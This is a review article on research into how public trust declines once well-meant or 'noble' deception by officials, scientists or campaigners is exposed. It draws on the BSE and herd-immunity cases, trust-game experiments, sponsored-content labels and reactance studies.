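# Evidence on the loss of public trust after well-meant deception is exposed

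## What exposed benevolent deception is and how trust is measured

In December 2020 Anthony Fauci, an adviser to the United States government on infectious disease, said he had given the public a low estimate of how many Americans needed immunity before the coronavirus would fade, partly because polls showed that only about half would take a vaccine. He raised the estimate when newer polls showed more willingness. Deccan Herald's *How much herd immunity is enough* quotes him as saying he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit".

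Benevolent deception means deliberately creating a false belief in people to benefit them or the public. Examples include a doctor giving a dying patient a kinder prognosis than the doctor believes, and a government playing down a known danger to prevent panic. The deception is exposed when the audience learns, or comes to believe, that someone misled it. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied how exposure affects trust, using laboratory games, surveys and records of how people behaved after real scandals. No single method covers the whole question. Laboratory games can isolate the effect of good intentions, but playing for a dollar or two is very different from dealing with a health ministry. Polls taken after a real scandal ask about the right institution, though many other things will also have affected the answers.

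### Lies, spin, withheld uncertainty and honest error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the person believe it. Under this definition, someone who sincerely says something false has made an honest error rather than told a lie.

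The herd-immunity figure began as an honest error. Early in the pandemic, epidemiologists calculated that each carrier infected about three others, so two in three people had to be immune before the outbreak would shrink. Most experts therefore gave a range of 60 to 70 per cent. Scientists later found that they had undercounted the first wave of cases, and at five infections per carrier the threshold is 80 per cent. An expert who repeated the lower range in good faith in the spring of 2020 was probably wrong but deceived nobody, while one who repeated it in December and privately believed the threshold was 85 per cent would have been lying.

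Spin means misleading by selecting or stressing true facts, without stating a falsehood. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. By the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition in *Why Leaders Lie*, Mary lied, because she used true facts to imply something she knew to be untrue. He uses "spinning" for milder cases, such as stressing the good news about the economy and leaving out the bad. Experimenters who describe a "lie" to their participants may be using either definition.

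A speaker who withholds uncertainty may well believe the main claim but leaves out the doubts or conditions attached to it. Until March 1996, the British government repeatedly told the public that beef was safe, while BSE, or mad cow disease, spread through the country's cattle. The official BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government did not lie, because it believed the risk to humans was remote. But the government had also introduced precautions in case the disease could infect people, and some of its statements failed to mention that the safety of beef depended on those precautions. The Inquiry found that the public took these reassurances to mean that humans could not catch BSE. When the government announced on 20 March 1996 that people probably had caught it, the public felt betrayed, and confidence in official statements about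 risk fell.

Fauci's interview remarks about herd immunity are hard to classify. He thought the true threshold lay between 70 and 90 per cent but declined to say 90 because he feared it would discourage people. His earlier figure of 70 to 75 was one he believed possible, but it left out the upper part of that range. That looks more like withholding uncertainty than lying, if it was deception at all. Days later he denied that he had moved the goalposts. KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* reports him saying that he had based his numbers on measles and not on polls, though some outlets had already called the interview a "confession".

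The motives for a deception can be disputed as much as the facts. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* described the reassurance over beef as an effort to prevent panic and protect exports, whereas the inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers. People also disagree about the early pandemic advice against masks, which Harvard Kennedy School's *A "Noble Lie?"* (2025) presents to students as either ordinary scientific uncertainty or a noble lie, and about the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which Mearsheimer counts as lies told by people who believed they were serving the national interest. Researchers can set the motive in a laboratory experiment, but the public has to guess a real official's motive, and an official who has just admitted to misleading people is not a reliable source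 on it.

### What measures of trust capture

*Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) adopts an earlier definition of trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. Institutional trust is the willingness to rely on an organisation's word or conduct. Most researchers measure it by asking people about it. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) put twelve questions to about 72,000 people and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Scientists averaged 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity and 3.55 for benevolence. Of the respondents, 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest, and 56 per cent thought most cared about people's well-being.

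Stated trust of this kind is easy to collect and easy to express. A respondent can call an agency dishonest and still do what it recommends. Some researchers therefore also ask how far people would rely on guidance in their own decisions. The dataset in *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* includes this measure. These answers are still self-reports, so they can also differ from what people do.

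A more direct test is whether people believe the next thing the source tells them. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted*, asked 439 American students to rate unfamiliar scientific claims from named researchers on a six-point scale, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. With one of the claims, every student also read that investigators had caught the researcher fabricating data in a different, earlier paper. This lowered their ratings by 0.79 points on average, about as much as learning that the study behind the claim had a serious flaw (0.63 points).

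Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results like this into standardised effect sizes. The most common is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Here the difference was 0.79 points and the standard deviation was 1.36, so *d* is 0.58. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.58 means that the average member of the lower group scores below about 72 per cent of the higher group. A large *d* does not always mean a large practical change, because even a small shift can produce one when answers vary little.

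Officials usually care most about compliance, meaning whether people take the vaccine or leave the flood zone. Much of the evidence on compliance comes as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found that people with more political trust complied somewhat more, with small to moderate correlations for outcomes such as vaccine uptake. A scandal that lowers trust won't necessarily lower compliance in proportion, because people who already distrusted the government in 2019 may differ in many other ways from people who have just lost trust after a deception was exposed.

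Support for the source's policy can also change separately from trust in the source. Mearsheimer argues that voters rarely punish a leader for lying about foreign policy when the policy works, and that when it fails they are angry mainly about the failure. He says he did not test such arguments systematically. If he is right, a study that measures only approval of the policy will miss much of how exposure affects the leader's credibility.

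Trust also rests on different beliefs about the source. Benevolence-based trust is the belief that someone means well by you, while integrity-based trust is the belief that they tell the truth and keep to principles. Selfish lies damage both, so researchers long had trouble separating them, but a well-meant lie can reduce integrity-based trust without reducing benevolence-based trust. Levine later told a general audience that after a kind lie she might trust the liar to help her in future and still be less likely to believe what the liar says. Researchers can use economic games to measure the two kinds of trust separately. In the standard trust game, a player decides whether to pass money to a partner, who receives a larger sum and may return some or keep it all. The decision depends mostly on whether the partner seems kind. Levine and Schweitzer added a game in which the player decides whether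 to rely on a partner's statement, which depends on whether the partner seems honest. A public agency needs both kinds of trust, but someone reading its leaflet about a new vaccine is mainly deciding whether to believe what it says.

### What to compare an exposed deception with

Any figure for "the loss of trust" depends on what exposed deception is compared with. In an invented example, trust in a health agency, on a scale from 0 to 100, ends at 70 if the agency deceives the public and nobody finds out, 60 if it is frank from the start, 55 if it makes the same false statement in good faith and then corrects it, and 45 if it deceives the public and is found out.

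| Exposed deception (45) against | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected deception (70) | −25 | What does getting caught cost? |
| Honesty from the start (60) | −15 | How much worse off is the agency than if it had told the truth? |
| Honest error, corrected (55) | −10 | What does the intent to mislead add to the damage of being wrong? |

The first row is for somebody who has already deceived the public and is wondering whether to confess, while somebody still deciding what to say needs the second row and the odds of exposure. With these numbers, deceiving leaves the agency with more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent, because the agency gains 10 points if the secret holds and loses 15 if it does not. The comparison with honest error matters most to anyone who wants to know whether the public minds the deception itself, because a corrected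 mistake also makes an agency look unreliable. Honestly giving bad news or admitting "we don't know" may also lower trust on the day, and a study that leaves out the honest alternative will then count the whole loss as an effect of deception.

Researchers also need to compare kind deceivers with selfish ones to learn whether good intentions reduce the loss of trust. Levine and Schweitzer argue that most earlier experiments compared selfish liars with people who were both honest and considerate, so researchers couldn't tell whether participants were punishing the lie or the selfishness. In their own experiments, they varied honesty and selfishness separately and added neutral controls.

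Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different information, can in principle provide all of these comparisons. Natural experiments, which use a real event that affected some people more than others, usually compare people who learned of a deception with people who did not, or who had less reason to care. A simple before-and-after poll matches none of the rows in the table, because it compares trust now with trust last year, and other things besides the scandal happened in between.

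### What a lie reveals about the source

Suppose a listener is 80 per cent sure that a source is principled and thinks that otherwise it is manipulative. She believes that principled sources deceive the public 5 per cent of the time and manipulative ones 40 per cent. Then one of the source's deceptions comes out. Among 1,000 such sources she would expect 800 principled ones, of which 40 deceive, and 200 manipulative ones, of which 80 deceive. Only 40 of the 120 deceivers are principled, so her confidence drops from 80 per cent to 33. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

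P(principled | deception) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 0.33

Another listener starts out equally confident but thinks that principled sources deceive 30 per cent of the time, for good ends. His confidence falls only to 0.24 / 0.32, or 75 per cent. Both listeners have learned of the same lie, but how much trust they lose depends on what they infer from it.

He never gave the source's word much weight, though he looks like the easier audience. His estimate of the chance that any given message was deceptive barely changed after the exposure, from 32 to 32.5 per cent. Hers rose from 12 to 28 per cent, so she still expects less deception than he does. A public that has learned to forgive well-meant lies may still think well of its officials while discounting much of what they say.

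Barnes and colleagues' results fit this picture. Telling students that a researcher's peers thought him sloppy lowered belief in his claim by only 0.15 points, while telling them of past fraud lowered it by 0.79. A paid link to the company that stood to gain lowered it by 0.59, even with no allegation of dishonesty. The students seem to have cared far more about character and motive than about competence. Kurt Dirks, co-author of a 2004 study of apologies and denials, similarly says in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that once people attribute a breach of trust to a lack of integrity, they weigh it more heavily than any later show of repentance. None of these breaches was well meant, so this evidence does not show how much a good motive would have helped.

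Real listeners also depart from the formula, under which someone who fully accepts that an accusation was false should return to her original opinion. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed more than 900 Americans mock social media posts that accused fictional politicians of misconduct, followed in some cases by a factual refutation. Participants still rated the cleared candidates below candidates whom nobody had accused, with a *d* of 0.50 to 0.56 immediately and 0.27 two days later. (These values are standardized by the spread of within-person differences, so they are not directly comparable with a *d* between separate groups.) The effect also appeared where participants remembered both the accusation and the refutation. Other experimenters have found that a retraction repairs the damage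 completely, so the size of the remaining effect is uncertain. Still, a false accusation can do some of the same damage as the exposure of a real deception.

### Why the question arises for AI safety campaigns

An AI safety campaign is an organised effort to persuade the public or officials that advanced AI could do grave harm and that they should back measures against it. Campaigners who think the danger is extreme can easily convince themselves that misleading people is justified, because a small deception seems much less harmful than a catastrophe. The uncertainty of AI forecasts gives them many opportunities to mislead. A campaign can spin the evidence by quoting only the most alarming of ten expert estimates, or lie by staging an accident with an AI system and presenting it as real. Few listeners can check such claims for themselves, so the campaign needs them to trust its honesty as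 well as its good intentions.

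## Laboratory experiments on well-meant lies

Economists and psychologists usually measure benevolence-based trust with the trust game. In one version that Levine and Schweitzer used, the first player starts with $1 and can keep it, which ends the game, or pass it on. If she passes it, it grows to $3, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $1.50. She therefore gains 50 cents or loses a dollar, so passing makes money on average only if the chance that her partner will share is greater than two in three. The players are strangers who play once, so only decency keeps the second player from taking everything. A first player who passes the dollar is therefore relying on her partner's character, although some people also pass because they enjoy risk or dislike unequal outcomes.

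### Lies that plainly helped

Levine and Schweitzer studied how people decide whether to trust someone who has just lied to them, beginning with a coin-flip game. A sender learned that a coin had landed on heads and told a receiver either "heads" or "tails". The receiver, who knew nothing else, then chose one. If the receiver chose heads, the sender earned $2 and the receiver earned nothing. If the receiver chose tails, the sender earned $1.75 and the receiver earned $1. Most receivers follow the message, so a sender who lied typically gave up 25 cents to get the receiver a dollar.

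The participants played the receiver without knowing these sums. After they had chosen, the researchers told them how the coin had really landed and what each choice was worth to both players, which exposed the lie and its motive together. The participants then played the trust game with the same sender. Those who had heard a kind lie passed the money more often than those who had heard a selfish truth (Study 1a in the table below). They had noticed the lie, since they rated the liar's deceptiveness at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the truthful sender.

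In Study 1b, participants trusted kind liars more than honest senders even though they had no favour to return, because they had only learned what the sender had told somebody else. The result was the same in Study 2, where participants had no sacrifice to reward because the lie cost the sender nothing or even earned him an extra 25 cents.

In all these comparisons, telling the truth had also left the receiver with nothing. For Studies 3a and 3b, Levine and Schweitzer reversed the payments for some senders, so that telling the truth could be kind and lying could be selfish.

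| Study | Participants | Partners compared | Passed money to the liar | Passed money to the truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 121 | Kind liar, selfish truth-teller | 56% | 32% |
| 1b | 257 | The same, with the participant as observer | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 293 | Liar who helped at no cost, truth-teller who did not help | 63% | 37% |
| 3a | 312 in all conditions | Kind liar, kind truth-teller | 48% | 47% |
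| 3b | 974 in all conditions | Kind liar, kind truth-teller | 71% | 66% |

When both partners had been kind, lying did not reliably change how many people passed the money. Kindness itself had a large effect. In Study 3b, 69 per cent of participants trusted a kind sender, 25 per cent a selfish one, and 47 per cent one whose choice they never learned. In Study 3a, participants rated liars as slightly less trustworthy than truth-tellers (3.05 against 3.46 out of 7), although they passed money to both equally often. In the larger Study 3b, kind liars and kind truth-tellers received almost identical ratings, and lying lowered the ratings only of selfish senders.

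In Study 4, Levine and Schweitzer measured integrity-based trust with a game they designed for the purpose, called Rely-or-Verify. A partner says whether a jar contains an odd or an even amount of money. The participant can rely on the claim, which earns her $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or check it and earn $1 either way. She should therefore rely on the claim only if she is more than two-thirds sure that it is true. The partner makes the most money when she relies on a false claim.

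Before playing, the 457 participants saw four of their partner's earlier decisions in the coin-flip game. The partner had either lied every time, which helped the receiver, or told the truth every time, which left the receiver worse off. In the trust game, 57 per cent passed money to the liar and 40 per cent to the truth-teller. In Rely-or-Verify, 37 per cent relied on the liar and 57 per cent on the truth-teller. Participants were thus more willing to give money to the liar but more likely to believe the truth-teller, even though the truth-teller's honesty had always hurt the receiver. They would presumably have relied at least as much on a partner who was both honest and kind, so the 20-point gap may understate how much lying reduced reliance.

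In a pilot study, 31 per cent of participants relied on a partner they knew nothing about. The pilot used a different pool of people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the kind liar was believed about as often as a stranger. He lost the credibility that a record of honesty would have earned him. A health ministry has more to lose than a stranger because it has usually built up such a record before it deceives anyone.

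### Lies that rest on a guess

The coin-flip lie clearly benefited the receiver, who got a dollar instead of nothing. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic lies*, studied lies whose teller has to assume what is good for the other person. In seven studies with 2,260 participants, they found that people penalise such lies, even though they appreciate lies with a clear benefit. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, describes the experiments in detail.

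The first experiment, with 192 participants, used the coin-flip game again. For some participants, the sender's lie replaced one gamble with another. The two gambles were a 50 per cent chance of $1 and a 25 per cent chance of $2.25. An earlier group had found them equally attractive, so a sender could only guess which one a given receiver would prefer. For the other participants, the lie got them two tickets for a gamble instead of one. Participants then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7. Where the lie brought a second ticket, liars scored 4.54 and honest senders 3.99, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Where the lie swapped the gambles, liars scored 3.62 and honest senders 4.94 (*d* = 1.20).

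The penalty was just as large with other choices. When the lie determined whether participants might win a McDonald's or a Whole Foods gift card, *d* was 1.55, even though, according to the instructions, the sender earned nothing either way. When it determined whether they had a chance of winning $10 that day or $30 in three months, *d* was 1.40.

To test whether participants were simply annoyed at getting the wrong prize, the researchers asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer the quick $10 or the later $30. In the game that followed, people whose outcome came through a lie were less satisfied with it than people whose outcome came through the truth (4.65 against 5.49 out of 7). The gap was no smaller among those who got the outcome they wanted.

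Lupoli and colleagues traced the harsher ratings to participants' beliefs that the liar did not mean well, that the lie violated their autonomy, and that the liar had guessed their preferences wrongly. The first belief matters most here. In the trust game, people forgave a lie because they saw that it was kindly meant. If a lie that rests on a guess no longer looks kind, the liar may lose benevolence-based trust as well as integrity-based trust. This is an inference, since Lupoli and colleagues measured ratings of character rather than money passed. But it is a fairly safe one, because in Levine and Schweitzer's Study 3a, perceived benevolence linked a sender's intentions to participants' willingness to pass money.

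A public campaign resembles the swapped gambles much more than the dollar, because its audience wants different things. Some residents of a threatened city would rather not worry, while others would want to know so that they could leave. A friend can find out which you would prefer, but a ministry addressing millions of people can at best learn what most of them want. In another of the studies, 388 participants read stories such as one in which a friend lies about her favourite dish to steer them towards a salad. They judged the liar's character more kindly when she already knew what they wanted, in this case to lose weight (4.54 against 3.99, averaged over all the stories).

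The benefit of a public deception is also hard to see, even afterwards. The receiver in the coin-flip game could see the dollar, but if officials exaggerate a danger and the disaster never comes, nobody can easily tell whether the exaggeration prevented it. Campaigners also usually gain something, such as votes, donations or influence. Levine and Schweitzer's participants did not mind a liar who profited, but they knew exactly how much he had helped. Lupoli's participants doubted the motives even of senders who had nothing to gain.

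Officials caught lying normally explain that they lied for the public's good. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, a press release about the research, says that such explanations do little to reduce resentment and quotes Levine's view that participants did not believe them. The experimental results are a little more encouraging. In one experiment with 528 participants, some senders added the note "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." It raised the liars' character ratings from 4.31 to 4.74, while honest senders averaged 5.28. But the note did not reduce punishment. Participants could take away up to $10 of a prize that the sender might win, and on average they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders, with or without the note. The note came with the lie, before the exposure, so it was not quite an excuse. When the fictional liars explained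 themselves after being found out, their ratings rose only from 3.89 to 4.08.

Lupoli also reports a test in which some readers learned of the liar's good intentions from the narrator rather than from the liar. In one story, a local official denies rumours of a security threat, and news later emerges that he knew of substantial evidence for one. The narrator told some readers that the official had sincerely been trying to do what was best for the public. This raised his rating modestly, from 3.27 to 3.65, which is still below the midpoint of the scale. The test differs from real cases in that the public has no narrator to confirm an official's intentions.

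### Whether trust recovers

These studies measured reactions within minutes of the exposure. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tracked trust over seven rounds of a trust game with 262 participants, almost all aged 19 to 22. In each round, the participant could take $6 or pass it to the same partner, which tripled it to $18. The fictitious partner was scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a handwritten note in which the partner promised to return $12. The partner's behaviour was therefore the same for both groups except for the false promises.

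By round 3, deceived and undeceived participants passed money at equally low rates. A difference emerged when the partner started to behave well. Among participants who received no further messages, the undeceived soon began passing again, while the deceived lagged by 30 percentage points in round 5 and 36 in round 6.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but their experiment included only four rounds of good behaviour, too few to distinguish a permanent loss from a slow recovery. The curve they fitted to those rounds levels off with the deceived participants 37 points behind, an estimate with a standard error of 17 points. The experiment does show that, with the same good behaviour, trust recovered quickly after selfishness alone but much more slowly after selfishness combined with lying.

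Promises and apologies helped even less. Before round 3, some participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9 from then on. Among people who had not been deceived, this immediately raised the share who passed by 58 percentage points. Among those who had been deceived, the increase was 51 points smaller, so the promise had almost no immediate effect. An apology made no detectable difference to either group. It expressed regret for taking so much money but did not mention the broken promises, so a franker apology might have worked better.

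Whether to apologise may depend on the accusation. As Schweitzer and colleagues summarise it, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) showed participants a videotaped interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Participants trusted her more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was one of incompetence, but less if it was one of dishonesty. An apology for a mistake suggests that the person will be more careful in future, whereas an apology for dishonesty confirms that she is dishonest. If there is conclusive evidence that an institution deceived the public, it would have to lie again to deny the deception or call it a mistake.

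The partner in the repeated game had lied to enrich himself, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long people remember a kind lie. The design also made it easier for him to regain trust, because participants saw what he would have returned even in rounds when they refused to pass him money. By contrast, someone who stops reading a health agency's advice does not find out that it has become reliable.

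### A noble lie exposed in a group

Deceptions for the public good are usually meant to make people cooperate, and Mörtenhuber, Nicklisch and Schnapp (2016) included one in a public-goods game. Four players each receive 20 units per round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 units, but each player does better individually by keeping all 20. Contributions normally decline over time.

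The noble lie was meant to stop this decline. After each round, players who had contributed more than the average were told that the average equalled their own contribution, so they could go on believing that the others were as generous as they were. The other players received accurate figures. After 20 rounds, some of the 49 groups learned about the manipulation, and all 49 then played another 20 rounds. The figures below are average contributions out of 20.

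| What happened after round 20 | Rounds 1–20 | Round 21 | Rounds 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure, and the lie continued | 10.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Exposure, followed by accurate figures | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| Exposure, and the lie continued openly | 11.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |

Contributions fell most in groups that knew the figures would continue to be false. Over the last 20 rounds, only the difference between these groups and the unexposed groups is statistically reliable. Round 21 is better evidence about the effect of honesty, because both sets of exposed groups had just learned the same unwelcome facts, yet only those who expected more false figures cut their contributions at once. In the exposed groups that received accurate figures, contributions started high and then fell as generous players saw how little others were giving. Part of the decline after exposure therefore came from disappointment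 with the other players rather than distrust of the researchers.

This experiment also produced the laboratory result most favorable to noble lies. Over all 40 rounds, groups that had learned of the lie contributed more (9.5 with accurate figures afterwards, 8.9 without) than groups whose figures had been accurate throughout (5.9). At these rates, players earned an average of about 25.7 units per round in the exposed groups that later received accurate figures, and about 23.5 in the groups that had accurate figures throughout. The lie went undetected for 20 rounds, and the gains in that time outweighed the losses after exposure. A lie exposed after three rounds might have left the group worse off.

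The gain came at the expense of the most generous players. About a quarter of all players saw inflated figures in nearly every round and kept contributing to groups that gave them back less than they believed. The instructions had warned everyone that the figures might be inaccurate, which probably reduced the shock.

Hoffmann, Lauer and Rockenbach (2013) earlier compared this kind of individually tailored lie with a uniform one that exaggerated the average for everybody. The tailored lie kept cooperation high, but the uniform one did not increase it, and participants disapproved when they found out. Officials who make a public announcement are mostly limited to the uniform kind.

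### Participants who came back after being deceived

Experimental economists generally forbid deceiving participants because they fear spillover, in which distrust spreads from the exposed source to others, so that people fooled by one researcher distrust the next. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested for this spillover with 261 people at the University of California, Berkeley. All played a trust game, supposedly with another person. For about half, the partner was really a computer, and the researchers told them so at the end. Two to three weeks later, everyone received an invitation to another experiment under a different researcher's name.

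Of the deceived participants, 51 per cent returned, compared with 58 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The results differed by sex. Deceived women returned much less often than other women (43 against 66 per cent), while deceived men returned somewhat more often than other men (65 against 48 per cent). The researchers made many such comparisons, so a few were likely to look striking by chance, and only the result for women remained statistically significant after a correction for this. Deception also seemed to put people off mainly when they had earned little in the first game, perhaps because they suspected that the researchers had rigged their payments as well. That pattern was not significant after the correction, but it would make sense if people tolerate a deception until they have some other reason to feel cheated.

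The deceived participants who did return behaved much like those who had not been deceived. When dividing $20 with a stranger, they kept $14.92 on average, and the others kept $14.58. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, 68 per cent of the deceived and 65 per cent of the others chose to betray. The clearest difference was in a series of choices between safe and risky lotteries, where 14 per cent of the deceived gave inconsistent answers, against 3 per cent of the others. Jamison and colleagues suggest that some of the deceived no longer took the research seriously.

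The experiment offers only weak evidence that distrust spilled over to a new researcher. But just 55 per cent of the original participants came back, and the most offended may have been among those who stayed away. Surveys of an institution's remaining audience after a scandal have the same problem, because the people who lost the most trust may have left.

### Small stakes, single partners and obvious benefits

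Participants in these experiments could lose at most a dollar or two, which made it easy to be generous to a liar. People who have closed a business or taken a drug because of official advice may judge a well-meant lie very differently. Receivers who believed the coin-flip lies also always got the extra money. Real deceptions can fail or hurt the people they were meant to help, and the experiments do not show whether people still give liars credit for good intentions when that happens.

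The games also involve a single liar, and nobody else offers an explanation of why that person lied. When a government's deception is exposed, journalists, opposition parties and rival experts give their own explanations, and some of them benefit if the public believes the most damaging one.

None of these experiments tracked the effects of a kind lie over time, as Schweitzer and colleagues did for a selfish one. The damage from a kind lie might fade quickly because people remember the kindness, or it might last because every later statement raises the same doubt. The evidence on individual lies also comes largely from one circle of researchers, since Schweitzer co-wrote both trust-game papers and Levine co-wrote the work on prosocial and paternalistic lies. Their results fit together well, partly because they used similar games and rating scales.

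## Experiments on recognised persuasion and resistance to pressure

People who discover that a ministry or a charity has misled them have to work out the motive themselves, unlike the players in Levine and Schweitzer's coin-flip game. Consumer researchers have studied how people do this, mostly with advertising. Health communication researchers have studied a separate reaction that an exposed deception can also provoke, the irritation people feel when somebody pushes them towards a choice.

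### How people judge a persuasion attempt

Persuasion knowledge is what people know or infer about a persuader's motives and tactics and use to judge a message. People build it up over their lives and draw on it when they think someone is trying to influence them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories of persuasion had ignored it.

Suppose a blogger praises a pair of headphones, and a reader then spots a line saying that the manufacturer supplied them free. She realises that the review is also an advertisement and infers a motive, perhaps that the blogger wants to keep receiving free products. The praise for the sound quality, which had seemed like an honest opinion, now looks like part of a sales pitch. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. The reader revises her opinion of both the headphones and the blogger, so she may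 doubt the next review even if nobody paid for it.

Whether people infer a motive depends on how easily one comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare, according to work by Campbell and Kirmani cited in *Persuasion and attitude change*, an online summary of marketing research. Someone who cannot think why a health charity would mislead her may notice an odd claim and think no more about it. A journalist who exposes the deception names both the tactic and a possible motive, so readers don't have to work them out themselves.

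People who recognise a tactic don't always condemn it, because they also judge whether it is appropriate. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* describes research by Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson in which customers saw some tactics as inherently manipulative but considered citing a third party's rankings legitimate and informative. This judgement affects what people infer about the source. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, they learn little about an organisation's character from a tactic they think decent organisations often use.

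People can also infer a bad motive where there is none. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes experiments in which Peter Darke and colleagues had sales clerks flatter people who were buying sunglasses. The flattery came before the purchase in one experiment and afterwards, when it could no longer win the sale, in another. Clerks in a comparison group chatted without flattery, and the 102 participants rated how trustworthy their clerk seemed. Darke concluded that shoppers assume the worst of a flatterer even when there is no obvious motive. If so, officials who mislead the public for its own good cannot count on people guessing that motive.

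### Labels on sponsored content

Many experiments on persuasion knowledge compare people who see sponsored content with a label, such as "#spon" on a tweet, and people who see it without one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 473 such effects from 61 papers. It expressed each effect as a correlation, positive if the label raised the outcome and negative if it lowered it. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2.

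Labels made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising and to understand that someone wanted to persuade them (both 0.26). The effects on credibility (−0.13) and opinions of the brand (−0.11) were small. Intentions to buy the product barely changed (−0.02, indistinguishable from zero). Credibility fell more in American samples (−0.23) than elsewhere (−0.03), so the average may not apply everywhere.

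Eisend and colleagues also estimated that recognising content as advertising had almost no overall effect on opinions of the brand (−0.02), while understanding its persuasive intent had a sizeable negative effect (−0.33). These estimates are less certain than the averages, because some of the correlations behind them come from only three or four results, and people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to see a motive. But they suggest that a campaign loses little when people merely recognise it as a campaign, and that the harm comes from the motive they then infer.

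Eisend and Tarrahi's broader meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), covers reactions to marketing in general. In most of the results, persuasion knowledge makes people more resistant to marketing and less favourable towards it, but the results vary considerably between studies.

### Pressure and reactance

People also resist messages they consider truthful. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that threats to people's freedom to choose cause reactance, a state that drives them to restore that freedom. According to *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019), the theory applies only to freedoms people believe they have, and it predicts a stronger reaction when the freedom is more important to them.

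When people feel that a message threatens their freedom, they can restore it directly by doing the opposite of what the message asks, which researchers call a boomerang effect. They can also restore it indirectly, for example by deciding that binge drinking isn't a serious problem or by disparaging whoever told them to stop. A health agency can therefore lose standing among people it has never deceived.

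Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly. For years researchers assumed it had occurred whenever a message failed, which made the theory hard to disprove. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen introduced a measure with two parts. Participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, from 0 to 4. They also write down what they were thinking as they read it. Coders split these notes into separate thoughts, discard feelings and irrelevant remarks, and count the thoughts that oppose the message.

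Dillard and Shen tested the measure with messages about flossing and alcohol. The data best fitted a model in which anger and counter-arguing were roughly equal parts of a single reaction. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants supported this view. Because people can also get annoyed by bad grammar or an ugly font, many researchers separately ask whether participants felt that the message threatened their freedom, using items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."

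Persuasion knowledge and reactance are easy to confuse because both can lead someone to reject a message angrily. Suppose a poster reads, "You must get your flu vaccine this week. Stocks are running out." One reader knows that clinics have plenty of vaccine. She recognises the false shortage as a sales tactic, concludes that the agency is manipulating her, and doubts the next thing it tells her. Another reader believes in the shortage but resents the word "must" and thinks up reasons not to go, though he might still trust the agency about side effects. Softer wording would placate him but leave her suspicions unchanged. Proof that stocks really were low would reassure her without making him feel any less ordered about.

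When a deception is exposed, people mainly react as they do when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. They may also resist, as they do under pressure, if they conclude that officials hid the truth to make a decision for them. Lupoli's participants similarly complained that paternalistic lies violated their autonomy.

Suspicion doesn't seem to require forceful language. The University of Oregon's *Study shows how ‘theory of mind’ affects skepticism of ads* describes an experiment in which 61 people considered an advert for a gentle, pleasant-smelling soap. For some of them, the advert included the line "You HAVE to buy it." People who were better at working out what others are thinking were more sceptical, whichever version they saw. But with only 61 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the versions.

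*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. Forceful language that threatened people's freedom increased anger (a correlation of 0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17) compared with gentler wording. People who were angrier or had more negative thoughts were less persuaded (correlations of −0.23 and −0.18, respectively).

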